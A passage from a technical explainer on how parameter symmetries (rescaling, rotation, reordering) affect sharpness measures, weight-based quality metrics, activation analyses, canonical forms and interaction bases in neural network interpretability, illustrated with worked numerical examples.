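Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling a network's weights can make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp, as long as it has some curvature. They multiplied the first-layer weights of a ReLU network by α and divided the second-layer weights by α. This divides the loss's second derivatives for the first layer by α² and multiplies those for the second layer by α². The network's function does not change, so its performance on new data stays the same.

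For one neuron with input weight w, output weight v and loss (wv − 6)², the curvature at a minimum is 2(w² + v²), which is why it rose from 26 to about 800 in the last section's example. Its lowest value is 24, when both weights are √6. Rescaling can't make the total curvature arbitrarily small when both layers contribute to it, although *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) claims that a function-preserving change can make it arbitrarily large or small.

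Dinh and colleagues also considered a definition of flatness that passes the test but is useless, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. Flatness here is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within a tolerance ε. In the one-neuron example, this region is a strip around the curve wv = 6, and its width at input weight w is 2√ε/w. The strip narrows as w grows, but too slowly for its area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for ReLU networks in general. The local learning coefficient avoids the problem because it measures how fast the volume within a bounded neighbourhood shrinks as ε decreases.

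Later researchers looked for sharpness measures that pass the test and still vary between functions. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights involved. In the one-neuron example, every entry of the resulting matrix is 2w²v² = 72 everywhere on the orbit. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* instead measures distances between weight settings by how much the predictions change. Dinh and colleagues had pointed out that such distances are zero along a continuous symmetry, so a formula that divides by them needs a rule for those directions.

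Another option is to combine sharpness with the size of the weights. According to *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), rescalings that reduce one often increase the other, so a combination is more robust than sharpness alone. Combining them doesn't help in the one-neuron example, because the curvature there is twice the sum of the squared weights, so both rise together.

A measurement that is unaffected by one symmetry may still change under another. The final layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. But *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that this shift can make a flatness-based robustness bound arbitrarily large. Cheng and colleagues' curvature measure depends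 on the size of each individual weight, so rotating a transformer's residual stream would generally change it too.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how well such measures, each paired with a measure of complexity, explain which trained networks do better on new data. Their curvature measure is invariant under rescaling, but it could fail when measured for infinitesimal changes to the weights. It often worked much better when measured for larger changes. The length of the weight vector isn't invariant, yet it was informative in some settings, such as ordinary gradient training with weight decay. Invariance therefore doesn't determine how useful a statistic is on trained networks, which only experiments can show.

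### Judging networks by their weight matrices

Some researchers hope to judge a network's quality from its weights, without running it on data. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) studied hundreds of published models and found that, among well-trained models, measures based on the size of the weight matrices correlated well with reported accuracy. They also examined measures based on a power law. If W is a weight matrix, the number of eigenvalues of WᵀW near a large value λ should fall roughly as λ^(−α). On this theory, an exponent α between 2 and 6 indicates a well-trained layer, a lower α indicates overfitting, and a higher α indicates underfitting.

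Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, apply Dinh and colleagues' argument to these measures. Multiplying the first layer of a ReLU network by b and dividing the second by b multiplies the first layer's eigenvalues by b². Rescaling can therefore give a layer's largest eigenvalue, the sum of its eigenvalues and related measures any positive value without changing the function.

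They add that averaging over the two layers leads to the same conclusion, but this isn't true for every measure they list. The logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rises by 2 ln b in one layer and falls by 2 ln b in the other, so its average stays the same. To change that average, you would have to rescale individual neurons by different factors.

The exponent α describes the shape of the distribution, so multiplying a whole layer by b does not change α. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, had already split their preferred measure into a scale part and a shape part, and the rescaling theorem undermines only the scale part.

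Mason-Williams and colleagues tested α by replacing a trained layer's weights with their values from before training (re-initialization) or with new random values (re-randomization). Changing some layers this way does not reduce performance much. The researchers argue that if a network works about as well after the change, a measure of quality should stay about the same too.

The experiment used 100 networks with 512 neurons per hidden layer, trained on the MNIST digits to an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent. The average α of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. Re-initializing one of the third to fifth layers reduced accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, but often moved α far outside the recommended range. Re-randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to about chance, so on MNIST only re-initialization came close to preserving the function. Both changes produced similar values of α,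 even though the network remained usable after re-initialization of most layers.

In GPT-2, re-randomizing a single layer often had little effect on predictions. The rank correlation between the new layer's α and the model's performance was −0.04, and −0.13 for GPT-2 Large. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) For Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, they report the share of next tokens it predicts correctly after re-randomizing one matrix at a time, averaged over layers:

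| Matrix replaced | Correct predictions | Average α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.7% | 4.8 |
| Queries, keys and values | 41.6% | 33.6 |
| Attention output | 42.4% | 23.4 |
| First MLP matrix | 32.2% | 29.3 |
| Second MLP matrix | 41.0% | 22.6 |

These changes don't preserve the function in the sense of the test. Losing 5 to 15 percentage points out of 48 is a considerable change in behaviour, although the loss will have been smaller than average for some layers. A defender of α could also argue that its values were correct in these cases, since a value above 6 should indicate an undertrained layer, and a layer of random numbers is as undertrained as a layer can be. Martin and Mahoney do not appear to have published a reply.

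Other results in the paper are harder to answer in this way. Of 10,000 untrained layers with 512 inputs and 512 neurons, about 17 per cent had an α between 2 and 6. Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained MNIST networks while holding α at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy between the three ranges. All of these networks did worse than ordinary ones, and the paper attributes this to the constraint itself. So an α in the recommended range doesn't show that a layer has learned anything, and a network can do well with an α outside it.

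An exact version of the test is also possible for α, and it shows that the fitted exponent can vary between networks that behave identically. Suppose each of four ReLU neurons takes a different input with weight 1, so that all four eigenvalues are 1. Multiplying the neurons' input weights by 1, 2, 4 and 8, and dividing their output weights by the same factors, changes the eigenvalues to 1, 4, 16 and 64. This changes the shape of the distribution without changing the function. GPT-2's MLP neurons can't be rescaled in this way, but the basis inside each attention head is free, so an invertible matrix can make all the eigenvalues of a head's value matrix equal.

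### Counting components in activations

Activations depend on the choice of coordinates too. Column-permutation parallel analysis is one way to count how many directions a set of activation vectors uses. It arranges the vectors in a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, then shuffles each column separately. This keeps the values in each column but breaks the relationships between columns. The method then counts the leading directions until it reaches one along which the real data vary no more than the shuffled data.

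Karasan tested a system that uses this count to judge whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The count sets how many directions the system keeps from the passage's activations, and the system's score measures how much of the answer's activations lies along those directions. The test covered five language models with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, three sets of questions, and five rotations of each model's residual stream, for a total of 75 comparisons. The model's normalization allows each of these rotations, and checks on sample prompts confirmed that the outputs stayed the same.

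In the median comparison, the count changed for 79 per cent of passages and the decision for 26 per cent. Most counts changed only slightly, by a median of 2 from typical values near 39. Randomness in the shuffling doesn't explain the changed decisions, because none of 1,200 decisions changed when Karasan repeated the analysis on four of the models with a new random shuffle and no rotation.

This happens because rotations preserve the variances of the data along its main directions but not the variances of the separate coordinates. Let S be the covariance matrix of the real data, whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. Shuffling the columns keeps the diagonal and, on average, sets the other entries to zero, which gives diag(S). After a rotation R, the covariance is RᵀSR, which has the same eigenvalues as S but usually a different diagonal.

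Suppose the activations have two coordinates and vary by 9 along one direction and by 1 along the perpendicular one. We can line up the coordinate axes with these directions or turn them by 45 degrees. With many tokens, the comparison is approximately:

| | Axes lined up | Axes at 45 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variances of the coordinates | 9 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Main variances of the real data | 9 and 1 | 9 and 1 |
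| Main variances after shuffling | 9 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Directions counted | 0 | 1 |

When the axes are lined up, the coordinates are uncorrelated, so shuffling has no correlation to remove and no direction's variance exceeds its shuffled value. At 45 degrees, the larger variance of 9 exceeds the shuffled value of 5.

The full system first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The shuffled data then have the same average covariance in every coordinate system, but the division depends on the axes and changes the real data's variances. In the example, these variances become 1 and 1 when the axes are lined up and 1.8 and 0.2 when they are at 45 degrees, so the counts are again 0 and 1. When Karasan left out the division to isolate the effect of the shuffling, 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed.

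Shuffling more often doesn't help, because it only estimates each coordinate system's own reference more precisely. Karasan also proves that no method that builds its reference from the table alone can keep every coordinate's values, treat all rotations alike and remove the correlations between coordinates at the same time.

Two alternative scores use only dot products between activation vectors, which rotations preserve. These scores changed by less than 0.0000001 under the same rotations, and they separated passages with evidence from passages without it about as well as the original score did. The rotations in the test tended to spread variance evenly across the coordinates, and other rotations might change the counts more often or less often.

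### Important neurons and similar vectors

Pruning methods remove the neurons that seem to matter least. One such method ranks neurons by the variance of their activations, but rescaling a ReLU neuron by s multiplies this variance by s². Suppose the running example, 3 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1), receives the inputs 2 and 4 equally often. The first neuron's activations are 4 and 8, with a variance of 4. The second neuron's are 1 and 3, with a variance of 1. If we change the first neuron's input and output weights from 2 and 3 to 0.2 and 30, its variance falls to 0.04, and the method would now remove it first. Multiplying the variance by the squared output weight gives 36 for the first neuron both before and after the change, and 1 for the second.

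Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested these rankings on an image classifier with 256 neurons in its last hidden layer. Asiaee used each ranking to choose half the neurons to keep, before and after a rescaling by random factors between 0.01 and 100. The overlap between the two choices, measured as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, was 0.35 for variance and 0.36 for weight magnitude. Two random choices would have an overlap of about a third. For variance times squared output weights, the overlap was exactly 1.

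On the original weights, the difference between the methods was small. Asiaee removed half the neurons, swapped activations between inputs, and compared the pruned network's answers with the original's. They agreed 67.5 per cent of the time when the invariant score was used to choose which neurons to remove, and 66.6 per cent when variance was used. In an image transformer, every method was within 0.7 percentage points of the unpruned model's accuracy after retraining, and random pruning gave the best single result. That model uses GELU neurons, so rescaling isn't one of its symmetries. The invariant score is easier to defend as a measure of a ReLU neuron's importance, but these tests don't show that pruning trained networks with it works much better.

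Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike a network's representations of two inputs are. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the last hidden layer's activations by an invertible matrix and put the inverse into the classifier that reads them. The predictions didn't change. In a small network trained on images of digits, the cosine similarity between two inputs' representations changed by 0.13 on average. Each input's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72, by the measure Asiaee used. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about eight entries, so fewer neighbours changed than the 28 per cent Cain infers.

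Cain concludes that representations are defined only up to an invertible linear map. This goes too far for activations that come straight out of a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The original architecture has no weights between the nonlinearity and the classifier that could hold the extra matrix. If we allow only changes to the existing weights, whether cosine similarity passes depends on where the vectors come from:

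| Vectors compared | Does cosine similarity pass? |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU activations | no, because neurons can be rescaled separately |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | yes, because rotations preserve angles |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | yes, after subtracting each vector's mean |
| Queries, keys or values in a head | no |

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) uses an invariance test to decide what to measure. Mazaheri reads a language model's residual stream through a Jacobian lens, a matrix for each layer that approximates how the stream there affects the final one. The test considers a second network that computes the same function but whose stream is scaled by a different factor at each layer. Its lens matrices differ in magnitude from the original's, so Mazaheri avoids measures that depend on magnitude and uses a concept's rank among all possible output tokens. That rank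 doesn't change, because the final normalization removes the scale.

A standard transformer can't be rescaled in this way because it has no multipliers on the connections that carry the residual stream from layer to layer. A measure that fails only this stricter test could therefore still support a claim about standard transformers.

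## Stating an explanation so that symmetries leave it unchanged

If a claim about weights fails the invariance test, there are three ways to restate it so that it passes. You can state the claim using only invariants, such as the product of a neuron's input and output weights. You can agree on a rule that picks one weight setting from each orbit (a canonical form) and describe that setting. Or you can let the claim change along with the weights, so that "neuron 1 detects edges" becomes "neuron 2 detects edges" when the two neurons swap places.

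### Claims built from invariants

In the running example, f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1), the slope rises by 6 at x = 0 and by 1 at x = 1. This description uses only invariants.

For a deeper ReLU network, you can multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its incoming weights and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor, so every path product stays the same. However, there are far more paths than parameters. The MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons has 25,720 parameters but 784 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 10 paths, or about 212 million. A path also contributes only on inputs that switch on all of its neurons, so a path with a large product may never affect the output.

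For an attention head, the invariants are the products W_Q^T W_K and W_O W_V. In GPT-2 small, each product has 589,824 entries, six times as many as its two factors combined. These entries still depend on the basis of the residual stream. Multiplying by the embedding and scoring matrices removes that dependence but produces the token table with 2.5 billion entries. The eigenvalues of W_O W_V don't depend on the basis either, and at most 64 of them are nonzero, but they don't determine which tokens the head affects.

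Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, give a complete set of invariants for the symmetries they study in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They use the identity ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z to split each neuron into a fold and a straight line. Neurons with the same boundary form a class, whichever side of it they are active on. Each class has an aggregate rescaled readout,

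β = Σ ‖(w, b)‖ a,

where the sum runs over the neurons in the class, ‖(w, b)‖ is the length of a neuron's list of input weights and bias, and a holds its output weights. The straight-line parts and any constants add up to a single linear function r. Two networks, possibly of different widths, are equivalent exactly when every β and r agree. The symmetries behind this result are reordering, rescaling, adding or removing superfluous neurons, and turning neurons around.

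The running example has β = 6 for the fold at 0, β = √2 for the fold at 1, and r = 3.5x − 0.5. Written out,

f(x) = 3|x| + ½|x − 1| + 3.5x − 0.5.

Splitting the first neuron into two copies with output weights of 103 and −100 leaves its β at 6, so the misleading −100 disappears. But the new form is harder to understand than the original, where the output at x = −10 is zero because both neurons are off. In the new form, it is zero because 30 + 5.5 − 35.5 = 0.

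### Representations that symmetries can reshape

Researchers often describe a layer by the inner products between its activations on different inputs, to show which inputs the layer treats as similar. Like cosine similarity, these inner products do not change when the residual stream is rotated, but they do change when a ReLU neuron is rescaled. In the running example, the activations are (4, 1) at x = 2 and (8, 3) at x = 4, so their inner product is 35. Multiplying the first neuron's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 raises the inner product to 3,203. If we first multiply each activation by its neuron's output weight, the inner product is 291 both before and after the rescaling.

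Theiss and colleagues show that all the symmetries they study affect activations only by adding a feature (the activations of one neuron across the inputs), duplicating a feature, multiplying a feature by a number, or reversing these operations. The table of inner products therefore has an essential part, which comes from boundaries where β is not zero, and an auxiliary part, which comes from neurons whose folds cancel or never reach the output. Symmetries can change the weight of each feature in the essential part and can put almost anything into the auxiliary part.

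They demonstrate this on XOR, a task in which the network has to say whether two inputs, each −1 or 1, differ. Of 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks they trained, 296 solved it. To compare them, Theiss and colleagues described each neuron by its boundary and by its output weight times the length of its input weights, then matched up the neurons. This removed the effects of rescaling and reordering, and the 296 networks fell into six clusters. Up to scale, two of the six types are

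A: 2 ReLU(y − x) − ReLU(y − x + 2) + 1

B: ReLU(x + y + 2) − 2 ReLU(x + y) − 1.

Both output 1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. They are different functions, because at (0, 0) the first outputs −1 and the second outputs 1.

We can now add the neuron 10 ReLU(x + y + 2) to A with an output weight of zero. The function stays exactly the same, but the inner products don't:

| Pair of inputs | A | B | A with the silent neuron |
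| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 400 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 800 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 808 |

The last column correlates at −0.02 with the column for A, which computes the same function, and at more than 0.999 with the column for B, which computes a different function. Theiss and colleagues use the same construction but also duplicate the added neuron.

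They prove that the range of correlations a network can reach with a fixed reference, such as recordings from a brain, grows with the network's width up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function the network computes. If no input in the test set is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), the range runs from almost −1 to almost 1 for any reference. With 100 test images, reaching the limit takes at most 4,949 more neurons than the minimum needed to compute the function. So a high correlation between a wide network and a brain doesn't by itself show that the two compute similar functions. These results show that such weights exist, but training may never produce such extreme settings.

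### Choosing one setting per orbit

Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, lists three requirements for a canonical form. It should be the same for all networks that the known symmetries connect, it should be unique or nearly so, and an algorithm should be able to compute it. Several rules for the scale of a neuron meet these requirements in the running example:

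| Rule | First neuron: input weight, bias, output weight | Second neuron | Ratio of output weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original) | 2, 0, 3 | 1, −1, 1 | 3 |
| Input weight of 1 | 1, 0, 6 | 1, −1, 1 | 6 |
| Input weight and bias of length 1 | 1, 0, 6 | 0.71, −0.71, 1.41 | 4.2 |
| Equal input and output weights | 2.45, 0, 2.45 | 1, −1, 1 | 2.4 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 2.45, 0, 2.45 | 0.84, −0.84, 1.19 | 2.1 |

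A canonical form gives everyone the same numbers to look at, and no more of them than there are weights. If each input weight is set to 1, the output weights are the changes in slope. But the last column shows that a result of the chosen convention can be mistaken for a finding about the network. One person could report that the first neuron's output weight is six times the second's, another could report that it is twice the second's, and both would be correct under their own rules. Changing the rule can even reverse the ranking. If the second neuron were ReLU(x − 10), its output weight would be 1 under the second rule and about 10 under the third, while the first neuron's would be 6 under both.

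*Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) builds on the fourth rule. If a neuron's input weights have length n₁ and its output weights have length n₂, multiplying the input weights by √(n₂/n₁) and dividing the output weights by the same factor makes both lengths √(n₁n₂). A neuron whose output weights are all zero has no balanced form. Terin applies the rule only approximately, by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes the average of (log n₁ − log n₂)², and calls this soft gauge fixing.

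In his test, networks with 20 hidden neurons learned a wavy curve in one dimension. A weak penalty barely changed the validation error (0.516 against 0.517), and a penalty ten times as strong raised it to 0.63. At a learning rate of 0.02, only training with the penalty remained stable, but its error was higher than that of ordinary training at lower learning rates.

Terin's description of the penalty as acting only on the redundant scale is true of its value but not of its gradient steps. Small gradient steps on the penalty alone preserve n₁² + n₂² but not the product n₁n₂. They would take the first neuron of the running example from weights of 2 and 3 to 2.55 and 2.55, which changes its slope from 6 to 6.5. The rest of the loss then has to reverse this change. An interpreter can more simply balance the neurons after training, which leaves the function unchanged.

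Choosing an order for the neurons is harder than choosing their scale. If they are sorted by the slope they add, two neurons that add 3.51 and 3.49 can swap places after a tiny change in the weights. Every sorting rule has a jump like this somewhere. In the running example, the two neurons have switch-on points and slopes of (0, 6) and (1, 1). If each moves gradually to the other's position, by routes on which they never coincide, the function changes and then returns to what it was. If the order never jumped, the neuron listed first would stay first, so the two pairs of values would end up listed in reverse. But the rule must give the same order for the same network, so the order must jump somewhere along the way.

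Kutomanov also names instability under small changes as the main weakness of existing orderings. He first divides each neuron's parameters by their length and compensates in the next layer. He then identifies each neuron by the set of sample inputs that switch it on, and matches neurons between networks by how much these sets overlap. Rescaling and reordering don't affect the sets, but the sets depend on the sample, and any two neurons that are on for every sample input have the same set. The sets also leave out the output weights, so a neuron that raises the output can match one that lowers it.

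For a head's value-output product, the natural canonical form is the singular value decomposition. It writes the matrix as a sum of separate channels, each of which reads one direction of the residual stream and writes another with a certain strength, called the singular value. If the strengths all differ, the channels are unique except for a pair of signs in each. If two strengths are equal, their directions can rotate together freely, and if they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can turn them a long way. Compare

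[ 1.001  0 ]  and  [ 1  0.001 ]
[ 0  1 ]       [ 0.001  1 ]

The two matrices differ by at most 0.001 in any entry, but the strongest channel reads along the first axis in the first matrix and along the diagonal, 45 degrees away, in the second. It is safer to describe the plane that the two directions span.

The decomposition also always returns perpendicular directions. If a head reads two features whose directions aren't perpendicular, at least one of them can't appear as a channel, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the channels that the head's features are independent. (A later section covers bases that researchers choose to remove freedom that depends on the data.)

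### Minimum norm

The last rule in the table, the smallest sum of squared weights and biases, also solves part of the problem with spare neurons. Theiss and colleagues prove that if the neurons at the essential folds can produce the linear function r on their own, the smallest sum in an orbit is 2 Σ ‖β‖, which is 2(6 + √2) ≈ 14.8 for the running example. At the minimum, the auxiliary part of the inner products vanishes because it would increase the sum without contributing anything. Each fold then adds to the sum in proportion to the size of its β.

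The only remaining choice is which way the neurons at each fold face. We can check whether this matters by multiplying each β by the unit-length vector of that fold's input weights and bias. If the results are linearly independent, all minimum-norm networks with that function have the same inner products, however wide they are. The running example passes because its results, (6, 0) and (1, −1), are independent. All six XOR types pass too, so the silent neuron would have to be removed.

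The conditions can fail in small networks. For example,

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) = ReLU(−x − y) + ReLU(x) + ReLU(y).

Here the three vectors add up to zero, so they aren't independent. Both sides have the same minimum norm, but the inner product between the activations for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.71 on the left and 0 on the right. The function x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) fails the first condition, because its two folds cancel and no essential fold remains to produce the slope.

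Theiss and colleagues also consider minimizing the size of the activations on a dataset together with the output weights, but this sometimes has no minimum. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 2) outputs zero for the inputs −1, 0 and 1, so rescaling can increase its input weight without limit and shrink its output weight towards zero while its activations stay at zero.

They interpret the result as weighting features by their contribution to the function. But β includes the bias, so it depends on where the input scale starts. If we measured the running example's input from −10 instead of 0, β would rise from 6 to 60 for the first neuron and from 1.4 to 11 for the second, although their changes in slope would still be 6 and 1. Minimum norm is also only a convention unless something pushes real networks towards it. We discuss whether training does so in a later section.

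### Claims that move with the weights

If the two neurons swap places, "neuron 1 adds a slope of 6" becomes false, but "some neuron adds a slope of 6" stays true. The first claim also stays true if we update its neuron number whenever we relabel the neurons. People usually talk about networks this way, which lets them refer to individual parts without a long list of products or a convention about scale.

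If we change the basis of a head's values by a matrix M, a vector v that the head stores becomes Mv, but a vector r that reads from the values becomes M^(−T)r. The dot product r·v, which measures how strongly the reader responds, stays the same. The two rules are the same for a rotation, so the distinction doesn't matter in the residual stream. But inside a head, treating a stored vector as a reading vector gives a claim that holds in only one basis.

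How an explanation should be worded depends on which symmetries the network has. "Some neuron detects large x" stays true when neurons are reordered or rescaled, but not when they are turned around, as the two ramp networks showed. "Some neuron's boundary is at x = 1" stays true under all three changes. "Exactly one neuron has its boundary at x = 1" is false if the network contains a duplicate of that neuron.

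Claims that something exists can also be too weak to be informative. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, the vectors for 768 prompts can be linearly independent. If they are, then for any labelling of the prompts, even a random one, some direction separates the labels perfectly. The claim that "some direction encodes whether the prompt is polite" passes every invariance test, but on such a small sample it gives no information about the network. It becomes informative if the direction also separates polite from impolite prompts in a new sample, or if changing the activations along it changes the output.

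### Two meanings of a readable parameter

Biologists who model how a DNA or protein sequence determines a measured activity also find that different parameter values can give the same predictions, and one of their results shows why no formulation has every advantage. A simple model predicts activity by adding a constant and an effect for the character at each position. For a single position that can hold A, B or C, a constant of 10 with effects of 2, 1 and −3 predicts activities of 12, 11 and 7. A constant of 11 with effects of 1, 0 and −4 gives the same predictions. Models that also include pairs of positions have far more redundancy of this kind. For a protein of 100 amino acids, about 193,000 of the roughly 1.98 million parameters in such a model are redundant.

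Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025), in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, distinguish two things that people may mean when they call a parameter interpretable:

- The parameter measures the intrinsic effect of an allele, here a particular character or combination of characters at particular positions. If you exchange the names of two characters, their parameters must exchange values and nothing else may change.
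- The value of the parameter has a meaning by itself, without any extra constraint to remove the redundancy.

They find that in many models, and possibly in all nontrivial ones, you can't have both. In the example, we could remove the redundancy by requiring the effects to add up to zero and storing only those for A and B, 2 and 1, since the effect of C must then be −3. But if we exchange the names A and C, the stored numbers become −3 and 1. Since −3 wasn't stored before, the stored parameters can't simply belong to A and B.

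Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney argue generally that a model must include complete sets of alleles, such as all the characters at a position, if its parameters are to follow their alleles. The features in each set can be combined into a constant, so raising all the parameters of one set and lowering all those of another leaves the predictions unchanged. A model with a single set can avoid this redundancy, but the examples they analyzed either have other redundancies or can't describe several alleles in one sequence, which is what such models are built to do. The first version of their paper (2024) claimed that this conflict between following alleles and avoiding redundancy holds for all nontrivial models of this kind, but the revision leaves that as a conjecture.

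Parameters can still be readable, but they need a constraint. If we keep all three effects and require them to add up to zero, their values are unique, and exchanging two names exchanges two values. The constraint we choose determines what the numbers mean. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows three ways to write one model of how the bacterial protein CRP binds to DNA. The first compares each character with the average at its position, the second with the character in a naturally occurring sequence, and the third with the best possible character. The numbers differ among the three, but the difference between the numbers for any two characters at the same position stays the same.

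They also warn that a penalty on large parameters during fitting selects one setting from each orbit but changes the model's predictions. Putting the parameters in a canonical form after fitting leaves the predictions unchanged.

Posfai and colleagues' theorems cover models that are linear in their parameters, so they don't apply to whole neural networks, but the final layer of a classifier has the same conflict. Giving each class its own weight vector treats all classes equally, but the values aren't fixed, because adding the same vector to all of them leaves the predictions unchanged. Dropping one class's vector fixes the values, but the remaining vectors then describe each class relative to the dropped one. Subtracting the average vector from every class's vector fixes the values and still treats the classes equally. Each vector then describes how a class differs from the average of the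 classes in the model, so adding a new class would change every vector.

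## Interaction bases and parameter decomposition

Invariants and canonical forms handle changes that preserve a network's function on every input, but they don't remove the directions that are free only on the data. Two families of methods try to deal with these. An interaction basis describes each layer's activations in new coordinates and drops those that never vary or never affect the output. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts and tries to identify the few needed to process each input. Much of the work on both comes from one group of researchers, first at the AI safety organization Apollo Research and later at the interpretability company Goodfire.

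### Coordinates for what varies and what matters

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the interaction basis in their paper on degeneracy. For a layer with activations h, let g_k be the list of derivatives of output k with respect to those activations. The method uses two averages over the data:

G = (1/n) Σ h h^T

M = (1/n) Σ g_k g_k^T, summed over inputs and outputs.

G shows which directions the activations use, and M shows which directions affect the output. The new coordinates come from three steps:

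1. Rotate to the eigenvectors of G, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and rescale the rest so that each has a mean square of 1.
2. Rewrite M in these coordinates, rotate to its eigenvectors, and again drop those with eigenvalues near zero. This rotation doesn't undo step 1, because G is now the identity matrix, which looks the same in every rotated basis.
3. Multiply each remaining coordinate by its root mean square effect on the output, so that important coordinates are large.

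A later version subtracts the average activations first. Suppose the running example, 3 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1), receives the inputs 2 and 4 equally often. Its activations are (4, 1) and (8, 3), which differ from their average by (−2, −1) and (2, 1). Both differences are multiples of (2, 1), so a single coordinate z, equal to −1 or 1, describes the activations. Raising z by 1 raises the output by 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so the network computes 20 + 7z.

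The equivalent network 2 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(3x − 1) gives the same result, since 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. So does 4 ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 2. Its second neuron has a negative output weight, but the new description doesn't include that sign.

Bushnaq and colleagues prove that the basis stays the same, up to signs, if you multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer's weights. This covers reordering neurons, rescaling ReLU neurons and rotating the residual stream. If M has repeated eigenvalues, the corresponding coordinates can still rotate among themselves. They present the basis as a remedy for dependent activations and gradients, but their proof also covers synchronized neurons, because mixing such neurons multiplies their activations on the data by an invertible matrix, as in the second network above.

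The basis can hide structure that matters. When a network has one output and a linear final layer, M has only one nonzero eigenvalue in the last hidden layer, so the layer reduces to one coordinate, which is the output apart from a constant. On inputs of all sizes, the running example's folds at 0 and 1 would be combined into a single nonlinear connection from x to the output and would no longer appear as separate features.

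The original method can also keep freedom that it should remove. Its derivation assumes that the size of an activation is independent of the size of the derivative it multiplies. In the earlier example of neurons that are never on together, a = ReLU(x), c = ReLU(−x) and a later neuron computes ReLU(c + wa − 1). Any negative w gives the same outputs. On the inputs −2 and 2, the method keeps one coordinate, which is proportional to the later neuron's weighted sum, c + wa − 1. Changing w from −1 to −100 changes that sum at x = 2 from −3 to −201, although the neuron is off in both cases.

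### From free directions to missing connections

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that removing degeneracy should make a network's parts interact less. Their proof uses a different construction from the interaction basis, and it covers dependent activations and synchronized neurons.

Suppose three activations satisfy h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on all the data, and a neuron in the next layer takes them as inputs with weights 2, 5 and 4. The weights 6, 9 and 0 give the same sum, so the neuron's connection to h₃ can be removed. If the next layer has 50 neurons, doing this for each of them removes 50 connections, one for each free direction that the dependence creates.

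For synchronized neurons, a change of coordinates removes incoming connections. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(2a + b) and ReLU(a + b) and are always on. Subtracting the second from the first gives a, and subtracting the first from twice the second gives b. Each new variable depends on one input instead of two, so two connections disappear. The number removed matches the two free directions that synchronization adds to ordinary rescaling. In general, a group of s synchronized neurons loses at least s² − s incoming connections if its activations are independent.

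However, the proof doesn't guarantee fewer connections overall. If two later neurons each take input from one of the original neurons, the network has four connections into the pair and two out of it. After the change, it has two in and four out, so the total is still six.

The construction also needs exact dependence, which real networks rarely have, so Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the interaction basis in practice. They prove that in networks without nonlinearities, a version of this basis makes connections as sparse as possible, with each coordinate connecting to only one in the next layer. Whether it makes connections sparser in other networks has to be tested experimentally.

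### The Local Interaction Basis in practice

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that measures each coordinate's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output, working backwards from the last layer. They compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them, regardless of whether those directions affect anything later.

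One test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks usually solve the task with waves of a few frequencies, so a good coordinate should follow a single wave.

- In the middle layer, PCA kept about 14 directions that seemed irrelevant to the output, across all five networks, and the local basis kept three.
- Among the ten most important coordinates in each layer, the two methods found the same number of nearly pure waves in three networks. Each method found more than the other in one of the remaining two.
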